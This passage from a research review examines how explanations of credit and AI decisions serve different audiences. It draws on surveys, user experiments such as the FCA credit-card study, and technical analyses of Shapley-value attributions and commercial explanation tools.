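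Importance hardly varied between the groups, so almost all of the difference comes from what people believed was available, and that belief can be wrong. Fewer than a third of end-users had heard of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limitations, compared with about 70% of builders and policymakers. An end-user and a builder could therefore use the same chatbot, which has a public system card, and disagree about whether documentation exists.

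Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether their tool had independent audits, and Smith and colleagues left such answers out when calculating availability. If 40 people out of 100 answer "yes", 30 answer "no" and 30 don't know, this method gives an availability of 57%, although only 40% know that they have the feature. Only 10 to 35 respondents were unsure about each of the features that people encounter during use, so those figures are more reliable.

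Smith and colleagues think the pattern reflects power, because builders have more say in which features exist and what form they take. The results are consistent with this, but the survey did not measure who makes those decisions. Smith and colleagues also recognise that groups may have different access to a feature, and that some people may not find existing information while others may find it but still not get what they need.

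These causes call for different remedies. If the invented lender published its scoring formula in a technical document on its website, a developer would count the formula as available. Our applicant might never find it, or might find it and be unable to tell which inputs led to her refusal. A link in the refusal letter would help her find the formula, but she would need a worked example to see how it applied to her.

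Confidence indicators had one of the largest gaps in every group, including builders and policymakers. This seems to contradict Kreiterling, who found that raw confidence figures made people uncertain, but the situations differ. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can use a confidence figure to decide whether to check the answer elsewhere. If a lender tells our applicant that its model was 83% confident in refusing her, the figure gives her nothing to check or change. People may also want such figures only until they see them, and neither study settles this.

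### How the scenario changed the answers

To find out whether priorities depend on the situation, Smith and colleagues gave everyone two scenarios. In the first, respondents imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is and ranked the features that might accompany its answer. The second scenario had higher stakes and differed by group. End-users asked about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers asked about transparency standards for a briefing, and builders compared models for a customer-service chatbot.

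The groups mostly agreed when given the same simple task. Sources, explanations and confidence indicators were the three most popular features in each group, although 72% of end-users chose sources, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders.

Priorities shifted in the second scenario. The share of respondents who put usage limits in their top three rose from 12% to 44% among end-users and from 15% to 38% among builders. The share of builders who chose at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers did not move towards governance features, even though they work on regulation. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because policymakers were still judging a chatbot's answer, whereas builders had to choose a system.

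The result supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's decision to start with tasks. A policymaker who checks a chatbot's answer wants much the same things as anyone else who checks one. By the same reasoning, a bank supervisor who reads a single refused application might want the same information as a loan officer, and would need different information only when judging the lender's whole model.

The scenarios differed in more than their stakes, though. The notice about limits with the question on the pole told people to use the system for study support and not for final academic claims, while the notice in the headache scenario told them to consult a medical professional. The second is plainly more useful advice, which may explain some of the rise from 12% to 44%. Everybody also saw the low-stakes scenario first.

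None of the scenarios made respondents subject to someone else's decision. In the headache scenario, only 8% of end-users put a way to challenge the answer in their top three, which makes sense because they could ignore the chatbot and phone a doctor. Our applicant cannot ignore a refusal, so she would probably care much more about challenging it, but her role differs from that of the surveyed end-users, who chose to use the tool themselves.

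### Who took part in the survey

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people, recruiting 290 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 110 through their professional networks. (An appendix mentions four more respondents, classified as "other".) They state in the main text that builders came mainly from Prolific, but in the appendix that builders came mainly from the networks. The totals are consistent with either statement. This matters because people who know researchers in this field may be unusually well informed about system cards and similar documents. If many builders came from the networks, the survey may exaggerate how well builders are served. The same concern applies to the policymakers, whom the researchers recruited mainly through personal contacts.

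About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 lived outside high-income and upper-middle-income countries. All respondents spoke English. Nearly 60% used generative AI every day, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than many borrowers. People who rarely use such tools might find even less of the information they want.

### What a frontier developer wants

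Companies that build the most advanced models now want interpretability research to help with safety sooner. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so developers may miss problems if they read only what a model writes. They therefore want to inspect the model's internal activity and, when it misbehaves, find out why. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

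### What people can report about their own needs

People can describe much of their own work reliably. An engineer knows who receives a model's explanations, and an investigator knows how long she has to clear a case. But Evite and colleagues caution that interviews may miss abandoned projects and compliance problems that nobody reports.

People find it harder to ask for something they have never seen. An applicant who has only received lists of reasons may not think to ask for a counterfactual. A researcher can show the applicant one, but the applicant's answer then depends on the other options and on how the researcher presents it. One of Evite and colleagues' participants suggested that a factor might rank last for this reason.

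A person's preference is also a poor guide to whether an explanation works, since explanations can make people more confident without improving their performance. If our applicant says she likes the attribution best, a researcher still has to check whether she can use it to work out what would get her the loan. She might misread the −20 beside income and be satisfied with the explanation anyway.

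These studies provide the least evidence about applicants. Only Kreiterling interviewed retail users about credit, and those interviews relied on scenarios. A researcher could learn more by asking people soon after a real refusal what they want to know. A second interview a year later would show which information they had used and whether it had helped them get a loan.

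## Experiments: do explanations help the people who receive them?

The refused applicant may like her explanation, feel confident about it, understand it or act correctly on it, and any one of these can happen without the others. For example, she might understand that card utilisation lowered her score by 60 points without noticing that the lender had recorded her utilisation incorrectly. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by giving people different explanations and then setting them a task with right and wrong answers.

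### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether interpretability tools help the people who build models. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about everyday problems with data and models. They then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census, along with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000.

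Eleven other data scientists each explored a model and answered questions about it. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The other five used SHAP charts for a more complex model of about the same accuracy.

| Problem | How the researchers included it | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
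| Debugging from a few cases | Asked how to improve the model, based on 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | Replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

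Because of the replaced ages, the model's predictions jumped at exactly age 38. A lender could create the same fault by filling in blank incomes with the average, $50,000, if most of the people with blanks had repaid their loans. The model would then give better scores to applicants with an income of exactly $50,000. A chart of income against score would show the spike, but seven of the eleven data scientists did not identify the equivalent problem with age. The only problem that nearly all of them identified was that the model dated from 1994, which people can notice without a chart.

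Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after standard tutorials. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they noticed suspicious things about it or were shown manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy it in these cases.

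All eleven people in the hands-on study had a tool, so the study could not show whether they would have found more problems without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners that included this comparison. A control group worked with ordinary code and outputs. Two groups also received fixed charts, from a GAM or SHAP, and two received interactive tools, from Microsoft or Google. All five groups answered the same questions about the data and the model.

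People with fixed charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People with interactive tools also relied on quick, inaccurate judgements, and they reported more mental effort and found their tools harder to use.

The 2024 paper attributes these results to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. Its example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived. Increasing the size of the passenger's family from three to five reverses this prediction, but raising the age to 70 doesn't, because the passenger travelled first class. Raising the age seems likely to work because older passengers were less likely to survive, so a person who stops at the first plausible answer won't discover the effect of family size.

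Practitioners who were less confident and more sceptical tended to answer more accurately. The analysis was exploratory, so it does not show that making people less confident would improve their answers. Experience did not prevent satisficing, although in 2020 it had been associated with more caution about nonsensical explanations. The two results are compatible, since someone may reject an absurd chart and still misread a sensible one.

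Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. Novices used interpretability out of curiosity, while experts used it out of caution and for efficiency. Caution may keep experts from trusting a tool too much, but wanting to be efficient could also lead them to settle for a quick answer.

### Showing people more of the model

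A lender could try to help applicants by showing them its whole formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether this kind of openness helps. They argued that researchers cannot change or measure interpretability directly, but they can change the number of inputs or reveal a model's workings, and then measure what people do.

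The experiments measured whether people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its predictions and whether they noticed its mistakes. In the invented lender's case, one group would see only the applicant's score of 560, while another would also see the formula. Other groups would see the same information for a model with more inputs.

The 2020 paper by Kaur and colleagues summarises the results. People found it easier to predict a model's output when it had few inputs. Neither fewer inputs nor visible workings made them more willing to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could also lead people to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to process.

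Suppose a clerk enters our applicant's income as $400,000 instead of $40,000. Her score becomes 500 + 800 − 120 + 100 = 1,280. Someone who sees only the score may notice that it is absurd. Someone who also sees the formula may concentrate on checking that 2 × 400 is 800, and accept the score because the arithmetic is right. That person would do well in a forward simulation test but still miss the clerk's mistake.

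Other researchers have since found similar problems. In their 2024 review of earlier work, Kaur and colleagues cite a study by Isaac Lage and others in which longer explanations overloaded people, and one by Gagan Bansal and others in which people took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. The experiment most directly relevant to borrowers came from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

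### The FCA's credit card experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant read a profile, which they had to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They knew the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. They then accepted the decision, challenged it or said they didn't know, and the researchers paid them for each correct answer.

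The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data overview.** This listed all six facts available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants. It did not reveal which facts the algorithm had used.
- **Features.** This listed only the facts that the algorithm had used, how important each one was and whether it had helped or harmed the application.
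- **Combined.** This added the sources and averages to the features explanation.
- **Combined with rule.** This also gave the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt collection account opened against them in the past two years.

The features explanation was like an attribution, but it used phrases such as "very important" instead of numbers. None of the four explanations was a counterfactual.

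Belton and colleagues used real credit files to build a simple decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment within a year. Each participant then judged five decisions based on the tree, in random order.

| Scenario | Main facts | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct approval | No debt collections or late payments | Accept |
| 2. Correct refusal | Four debt collections, 96% of the credit limit used, income of £21,117 | Accept |
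| 3. Wrong data | The lender's message includes a debt collection that isn't in the profile | Challenge |
| 4. Too much weight on one fact | One debt collection, but an income of £180,000 and only 11% of the limit used | Challenge |
| 5. Important fact ignored | One late payment and 80% of the limit used, but an income of £280,000 | Challenge |

Participants could check for a definite mistake only in scenario 3. In scenarios 4 and 5, the algorithm had followed its own logic, so they had to decide that the logic was poor. The right answers in those two scenarios depended on the researchers' predictions of who would miss payments. A cautious lender might defend refusing anyone with a recent debt collection, and Belton and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders may use other criteria.

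The table below shows the percentage of people in the data overview group who responded correctly, followed by each other group's difference from it in percentage points. The last two rows show what people reported about themselves.

| | Data overview | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| 1. Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
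| 2. Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 4. Too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5. Important fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

The data overview did best on average because it helped people challenge faulty logic. Of the people who saw it, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so they were not challenging every refusal. Only about 31% of those shown the exact rule challenged the refusal of someone who earned £280,000.

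### Wrong data and the right reason

Belton and colleagues concluded that the data overview impaired people's ability to spot wrong data. It had only a small effect on how many people challenged the decision. In scenario 3, 92% of the overview group did so, compared with about 95% of the features and combined groups. But an applicant also has to know what to complain about, and the lender said in its message that it would reconsider a decision only for a valid reason.

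The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of the people who correctly challenged a decision also picked the right reason from a list. In scenario 3, 69% of the overview group did so, compared with 80% of the features group. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group that challenged the decision gives the share that both challenged it and picked the right reason, which is about 64% for the overview group and about 76% for the features group. On this stricter measure, the overview group's disadvantage is about 12 points, instead of 2 for challenges alone.

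The overview also did better in scenario 5, where the same calculation gives about 31%, compared with 16% for the features explanation. In scenario 4, fewer than one in five challengers in any group chose the official reason, and most said that the algorithm had ignored something relevant. Their answer was reasonable, because the official reason also included the algorithm's failure to consider other important information.

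The best explanation therefore depends partly on which mistakes lenders make. Suppose a lender's two kinds of logical error are equally common. Based on the challenge rates alone, the features explanation would beat the overview only if wrong data caused roughly four in five of the lender's mistakes. The experiment gave every scenario equal weight, so it could not show how common each kind of mistake is.

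### Why extra detail made people worse judges

Belton and colleagues offered two hypotheses, which they called speculative. The first is that people spot simple errors more easily when they have less to read. In scenario 3, the false debt collection was one of six facts in the data overview but the only fact in the features explanation. People who saw the combined explanation with the exact rule did about 2 points worse than those who saw it without the rule, which fits this idea. But the idea cannot explain the results for faulty logic, where people who saw the data overview did best even though it listed the most facts.

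The other hypothesis is that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the logic is good. Someone who reads that the lender rejects everyone with a recent debt collection can confirm that the applicant had one and stop there. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced correct challenges from 71% to 59% in scenario 4, and from 36% to 31% in scenario 5. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the two explanations differed only in the rule.

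The overview may have outperformed the features explanation simply because it prompted participants to notice what the algorithm had missed, not because the lender withheld its logic. In scenario 4, the overview showed the applicant's income of £180,000 right beside the average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to remember it from the profile. The overview also warned that the algorithm did not always consider everything on the list, which may have made participants look for omissions.

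A further experiment could help decide between the two accounts by adding a row for income to the features explanation, marked "not used". If people then challenged faulty logic as often as the overview group did, the missing income figure was probably why the original features group challenged it less. Lenders could then show applicants more of the logic without making them worse at judging it, as long as they also showed what the algorithm had left out.

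### Confidence and understanding in the FCA experiment

The three groups that learned how the algorithm worked had more people who felt confident, but they also made more mistakes. Confidence here meant feeling able to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", so someone could honestly report it and still fail to recognise a bad decision. The results show that confidence is a poor substitute for testing people's judgement, but they don't show that the most confident individuals judged worst, because the comparison is between groups.

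Understanding didn't always lead to better judgement either. Belton and colleagues showed everyone the correctly refused application again and asked which change would most likely get it approved. In the overview group, 67% correctly chose fewer debt collections. The share was 16 to 18 percentage points higher in the other groups, presumably because their explanations had ranked the facts by importance.

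So our applicant might do better with a features explanation if she wants to qualify next year, and with a data overview if she wants to know whether the lender's reasoning was sound. She has reason to want both, but the combined explanation did no better than the features explanation at helping people challenge faulty logic.

The other two questions about understanding are less informative. On one, only 46% of the overview group and 34% of the group with the rule knew that the algorithm compared applicants with similar people and flagged risky cases for staff to review. The other was about debt collections according to the main paper, but the question printed in the FCA annex is about income, so the results are hard to interpret.

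The experiment's size and random assignment make its comparisons between explanations reliable for this task. But its participants judged imaginary applications, with simple tables and small payments. Someone who has actually been refused a loan might read the letter more carefully, or be too upset to read it well. Real applicants also have no researcher to guarantee that the profile they see is true, though they know their own history.

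### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

People may also read an explanation correctly and then infer something it doesn't contain. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, people did this without noticing. Showing them three kinds of explanation on one screen did not reliably help, because they tended to choose a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. About half the participants saw attributions. The rest saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score would change if a single input varied. For our applicant, the ICE curve for card utilisation would be a straight line from 680 points at zero utilisation to 530 at full utilisation. It would show her how much paying off the card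 could raise her score, but not how much utilisation had contributed to her refusal compared with her income and credit history.

Some participants received only the explanation and a short note on what it conveyed. Others could also ask a chatbot questions. One version of the chatbot told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and why. The full version, called Explanation Navigator, also showed them a different explanation that could.

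All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants gave that answer to those six questions.

| | Attribution | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

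Without a chatbot, people who saw attributions correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that the attribution could answer, but they were wrong about 71% of the time when it did not contain the answer. A researcher who asked only the first kind of question would have overestimated how well people understood attributions.

Although understanding differed between the groups, participants rated the explanations about equally easy to understand with either chatbot or none. Among those who saw attributions, the chatbot that only explained the limits improved understanding but made the explanation seem less detailed. A lender that relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove a warning that was helping its customers.

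Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and had to ask at least ten questions before the test. They may also have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. But people who used Explanation Navigator also did better on questions the explanation could answer, so they were not choosing "cannot tell" indiscriminately.

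The scoring was also strict. A participant who relied on knowing from experience that paying bills on time usually improves a credit score would be marked wrong if the explanation didn't say so. Xuan and colleagues tested whether participants understood the explanation, and didn't ask them to decide what to do about a refusal. Many people who fail such a test might still make a sensible decision about that.

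### What underwriters and consumers preferred

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, tested explanations written for two audiences. They trained a small language model, LEXMA, to decide on US mortgage applications and explain its decisions. It writes a technical note for loan staff and a polite, plain-language message for the applicant. The researchers trained the tone of the applicant messages separately, so that a friendlier style would change the decisions as little as possible.

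Three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, compared LEXMA's notes with those of the original, untrained model. They reviewed ten applications each and preferred LEXMA's notes in 24 of the 30 comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the notes explained the decisions at an average of 3.6 for LEXMA and 2.4 for the original model.

Another 110 people, recruited online, each compared messages about five applications and, for each application, chose the message they would rather receive as the applicant. Cheng and colleagues excluded two people who had answered too quickly, which left 536 comparisons. People preferred LEXMA's message in 418 of them, or 78%. They also rated its messages as clearer, fairer and easier to act on, and gave them an average satisfaction rating of 4.4, compared with 3.7 for the other messages.

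The professionals may have preferred LEXMA's notes largely because they agreed with its decisions, so these results do not show that the explanations themselves were better. With the prompt for loan staff, LEXMA matched the lender's real decision about 85% of the time, and the original model only 63%. The professionals' ratings changed most, from 2.2 to 3.9, for how well the explanation fitted the decision and the file.

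The consumer comparison has another problem. The paper's accuracy figures imply that LEXMA's consumer version approved about 88% of the test applications and the original model about 59%. If the messages in the study followed a similar pattern, many people were choosing between an approval and a refusal, and most applicants would prefer the approval.

The politeness results add to this suspicion. An automatic measure gave the two models' messages the same average politeness score, 0.223, but people rated LEXMA's messages as noticeably more polite. They may have been responding to qualities that the measure missed, or to good news. A fairer test would compare two explanations of the same decision.

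### Which loan feedback people find useful

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied semi-factual explanations, which begin with "even if" and, unlike counterfactuals, name a change that would leave the decision the same. A lender could tell our applicant, "Even if you had earned $50,000, we would still have refused you," since that income would give her a score of 580. This would correct the belief that an average salary would have been enough.

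Aryal and Keane's method adds a second fact that helps explain the result, for example that the applicant would still be refused because she uses 80% of her card limit. In their first user study, 15 people read 32 loan scenarios and chose the feedback they thought would be most useful to the customer. They preferred the version with the added fact in 69% of the scenarios where the lender approved the loan and 80% of those where it refused.

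In the second study, 15 other people chose between plain "even if" statements that the researchers' method had rated as good or bad. They picked those rated good 69% of the time for approvals and 81% for refusals, which suggests that the method's ratings roughly match people's preferences.

The studies were small, and each person made 32 choices, so the hundreds of choices are weaker evidence than if each had come from a different person. Participants also couldn't choose a counterfactual. Aryal and Keane cite an earlier finding by Eoin Kenny and Weipeng Huang that semi-factuals are more useful after an approval and counterfactuals are more useful after a refusal. Our applicant might find it more useful to learn that cutting her utilisation to 53% would get her the loan than to learn why a higher salary wouldn't.

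Neither study required participants to use the feedback. Aryal and Keane could have tested its usefulness by asking participants to recommend the customer's next step and checking whether the model would then approve the loan. The added fact might help participants with this task, or it might only make the sentence sound more complete.

### Which audiences researchers have tested

The table places these studies on Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels. None is functionally-grounded, since all had human participants. In those marked "partly application-grounded", professionals did only part of their normal work or a simplified version of it.

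| Study | Participants | Level | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues (2020) | 11 data scientists observed, 197 surveyed | Partly application-grounded | Comprehension, finding faults |
| Kaur and colleagues (2024) | 119 machine-learning practitioners | Partly application-grounded | Comprehension, confidence |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Lay people | Human-grounded | Comprehension, noticing mistakes |
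| Belton and colleagues | 8,860 UK adults | Human-grounded | Comprehension, confidence, correct challenges |
| Xuan and colleagues | 316 people, mostly with little knowledge of AI | Human-grounded | Comprehension, opinions of the explanation |
| Cheng and colleagues, staff notes | 3 mortgage professionals | Partly application-grounded | Preference, ratings |
| Cheng and colleagues, consumer messages | 110 people recruited online | Human-grounded | Preference, ratings |
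| Aryal and Keane | 30 people in two studies | Human-grounded | Preference |

None of the four lending experiments included a group that received a decision with no explanation, so they can show that one explanation works better than another, but not that any of them works better than none. Belton and colleagues left out such a group because they thought people could not usefully judge a decision without information about it. That is true of the wrong data in scenario 3, which only the explanation revealed. But participants could have objected to the refusal of someone earning £280,000 after reading only the profile and the decision, and they might have done so more often without an explanation to reassure them.

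These studies also provide little evidence about real applicants, because participants only imagined being refused. None followed refused applicants to see who later qualified for credit.

Loan officers are another neglected group. Cheng and colleagues asked three professionals which notes they preferred, but did not measure whether the notes improved their decisions. An officer might like a well-written note and be more likely to follow a bad recommendation because of it.

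None of these experiments included supervisors, which is the most serious omission. Results for data scientists may not apply to supervisors, who have different training and no stake in deploying the model. Researchers could build the 2020 study's hidden faults, such as duplicate categories, into a lending model and count how many of the faults the supervisors' staff find with and without explanations.

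The FCA's results suggest that such an experiment should include a lender that consistently applies an unsound decision rule. A supervisor who receives the exact rule may confirm that the lender followed it consistently but overlook that the rule is unsound. Supervisors' expertise might protect them from this mistake, but an experiment with members of the public cannot show whether it does.

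## Explanation methods tested on credit data

Researchers can partly test an explanation method before anyone reads its explanations. They can run it on real loan records, improve an input that it identifies as important, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this functionally-grounded evaluation. It can catch an explanation that is wrong about the model, but it can't show that an explanation helps a loan officer or an applicant.

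### One dataset, three explanations

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit from IBM, with a lending demonstration. The demonstration uses data on 10,459 applications from homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record has 23 facts from a credit report and shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. In the demonstration, a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer each receive a different explanation.

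Arya and colleagues choose the methods by asking a few questions. Does the person want to understand the whole model or one prediction? Can they read the model itself, or do they need a post-hoc method? Should the explanation consist of inputs, past cases or a simpler model? The officer and the customer both need a post-hoc explanation of one prediction. The explanations differ only in what they consist of, which is past cases for the officer and inputs for the customer.

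The data scientist gets models that anyone can read. One algorithm starts with a few candidate rules, looks for others that would improve the predictions, and picks a short set, penalizing each extra condition. It produced two rules based on a ready-made risk score (higher is better) and the number of accounts a borrower has paid on time. The rules predict trouble for borrowers with a score of 75 or less and at most 17 such accounts, and for those with a score of 72 or less and more than 17. Together they classified 69.7% of new cases correctly. A second algorithm, which adds up 36 weighted terms, classified 72.6% correctly.

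For the loan officer, a method called ProtoDash picks a few past borrowers whose records together resemble the applicant's, and gives each a weight. It is designed to cover several kinds of similarity, so one borrower may share the applicant's short history and another her heavy debts. The toolkit also rates how closely each fact matches. It divides the difference between the applicant's figure and the past borrower's by the standard deviation (a measure of how much that fact varies between people), then raises e to minus the result. If the standard deviation of card utilisation is 20 percentage points, a past borrower at 70% would match our applicant's 80% with a rating of e^−0.5, or about 0.61. An identical figure would rate 1.

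In IBM's example, the officer looks up a customer called Robert, sees three similar borrowers who all defaulted, and decides to refuse him for the time being. The three defaults are weaker evidence than they look, because ProtoDash searches only among people with the outcome that the model predicted for Robert. Similar people who repaid cannot appear on the list. The three borrowers are also not like Robert in every respect. He has used 21% of his revolving credit, and one of them has used 85%.

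The customer gets a contrastive explanation, which is similar to a counterfactual and lists small changes that would have reversed the decision. One refused customer needed to raise her risk score from 65 to 81, the average age of her accounts from 52 to 66 months, and the number of her satisfactory accounts from 17 to just over 21. An approved customer learns which facts were enough for approval. In one case, the customer would still have been approved if the average age of the accounts had fallen from 65 months to 4, as long as the risk score and two other facts stayed the same.

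The method considers only facts that someone could add or increase, so its advice would never include cutting our applicant's card utilisation from 80% to 53%. "Raise your risk score" is hard to act on, since that score already sums up the rest of the credit report.

Arya and colleagues showed that a programmer can produce all three explanations from the same records, but they did not test whether the explanations would help any of the three people make better decisions. The explanations also concerned two different models, since the data scientist saw the rules while the officer and the customer asked about a neural network. A follow-up paper, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), repeats that different people need different techniques, but the demonstration illustrates this view without testing it.

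### Two problems and one refusal

SHAP gets its arithmetic from Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a credit model the inputs are the team, and the output is what they have won or lost. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

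The formula amounts to starting with the baseline person, switching the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and noting how much each switch changes the output. This is done in every possible order, and the changes for each input are then averaged.

Take a new invented lender that refuses anyone whose income is low or whose card utilisation is high. The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The baseline person has neither problem, and the applicant has both. If income switches first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and then utilisation changes nothing. If utilisation switches first, income changes nothing. The Shapley value for income is therefore

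½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and utilisation also gets ½.

Another common approach removes one problem at a time from the applicant's file. With a good income she is still refused because of her utilisation, so income gets a score of 0. With low utilisation she is still refused because of her income, so utilisation also gets 0. By this method, neither problem contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual gives a third answer, that she must fix both.

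Now suppose a second lender refuses people only if they have both problems. The table compares the two rules for the same applicant.

| Method | Refuse if income is low OR utilisation is high | Refuse if income is low AND utilisation is high |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Removing one problem at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Counterfactual | Fix both | Fix either |

All of these answers are correct. The Shapley values divide up responsibility for the refusal, and they are the same for both lenders even though the applicant needs different advice from each. A better-paid job would get her the loan at the second lender but not at the first. If the first lender's letter correctly gives her low income as a reason but leaves out her utilisation, she could spend a year finding that job, apply again and be refused because of her utilisation.

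### When the main reason depends on the method

In that example the two problems tie. With a third input, two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose a lender gives a total of 10 risk points for low income, high utilisation or both, and 3 more for a short credit history. It refuses applicants with 10 points or more. An applicant with all three problems has 13.

Her Shapley values are 5 for income, 5 for utilisation and 3 for history. Removing one problem at a time gives 0, 0 and 3. A lender using the first method would tell her that income and utilisation mattered most, while one using the second would name her short history. A longer history would only bring her down to 10 points, and she would still be refused.

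This can't happen with the linear formula from the start of the report, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal both reproduce the shares of −20, −60 and −20. The two methods give different results when inputs interact, and lenders use machine learning partly because it can learn such interactions.

Automatic checks can run into the same trouble. IBM's toolkit rates an attribution by replacing each input in turn with a neutral value and testing whether inputs with larger shares cause larger drops in the model's confidence. For the lender that refuses people with either problem, no single replacement changes the output, so the check has no drops to compare.

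An attribution also depends on the baseline, which can shift over time. Suppose a recession pushes the average applicant's card utilisation from 40% to 60%. In the linear formula, utilisation's contribution to our applicant's score shrinks from −60 to −30, although she still scores 560. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) studied this problem with loan records from 2015 to 2024. It compared ordinary SHAP, which keeps its reference group fixed, with three versions that adjust to new borrowers. Two of these in particular gave steadier explanations over time, with no loss of predictive accuracy.

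Steadier explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, though. If the population has changed, an accurate comparison with the average applicant should change too. Shivogo also reports smaller disparities between demographic groups. Changing the explanations doesn't change any decisions, but the study also adjusted the pass marks for different groups, which could change who gets a loan.

### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

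Explanation methods are well known to disagree with one another. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists this among the documented faults of attribution, citing 2024 work by Krishna and others. A lender needs to know whether the tools on sale disagree about ordinary loan applications, and whether any of them can be trusted.

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with FinRegLab to find out. They evaluated tools from seven companies, along with some open-source ones. The data came from a credit bureau and represented consumers across the United States between 2009 and 2017. Everyone explained the same four models:

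- a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum much like the invented formula into a probability
- a small neural network with only a few inputs
- a large neural network with hundreds of inputs
- an XGBoost model, which builds many decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it

Four of the companies also supplied models of their own.

Blattner and Spiess asked whether an explanation tool correctly identified the inputs behind a prediction (fidelity), whether different tools identified the same ones (consistency), and whether the information they gave was good enough for a task such as improving a borrower's chance of approval (usability).

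They had no list of true reasons to check the tools against, so they tested fidelity indirectly. In one test, they took the inputs a tool had named for a refused applicant and looked at other applicants with similar values for those inputs. If the tool was right, the model should tend to refuse those people too. In another test, they improved the named inputs and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, then did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

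Some tools passed both tests, though no tool was best at everything. Other tools did no better than the random choice, so a lender using them would be giving applicants essentially arbitrary reasons for a refusal. The good tools tended to work well on both simple and complex models, while the poor ones did badly even on simple models. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that uses one.

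Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that the tests can show whether a tool beats random selection or another tool, but not whether it found the most important inputs.

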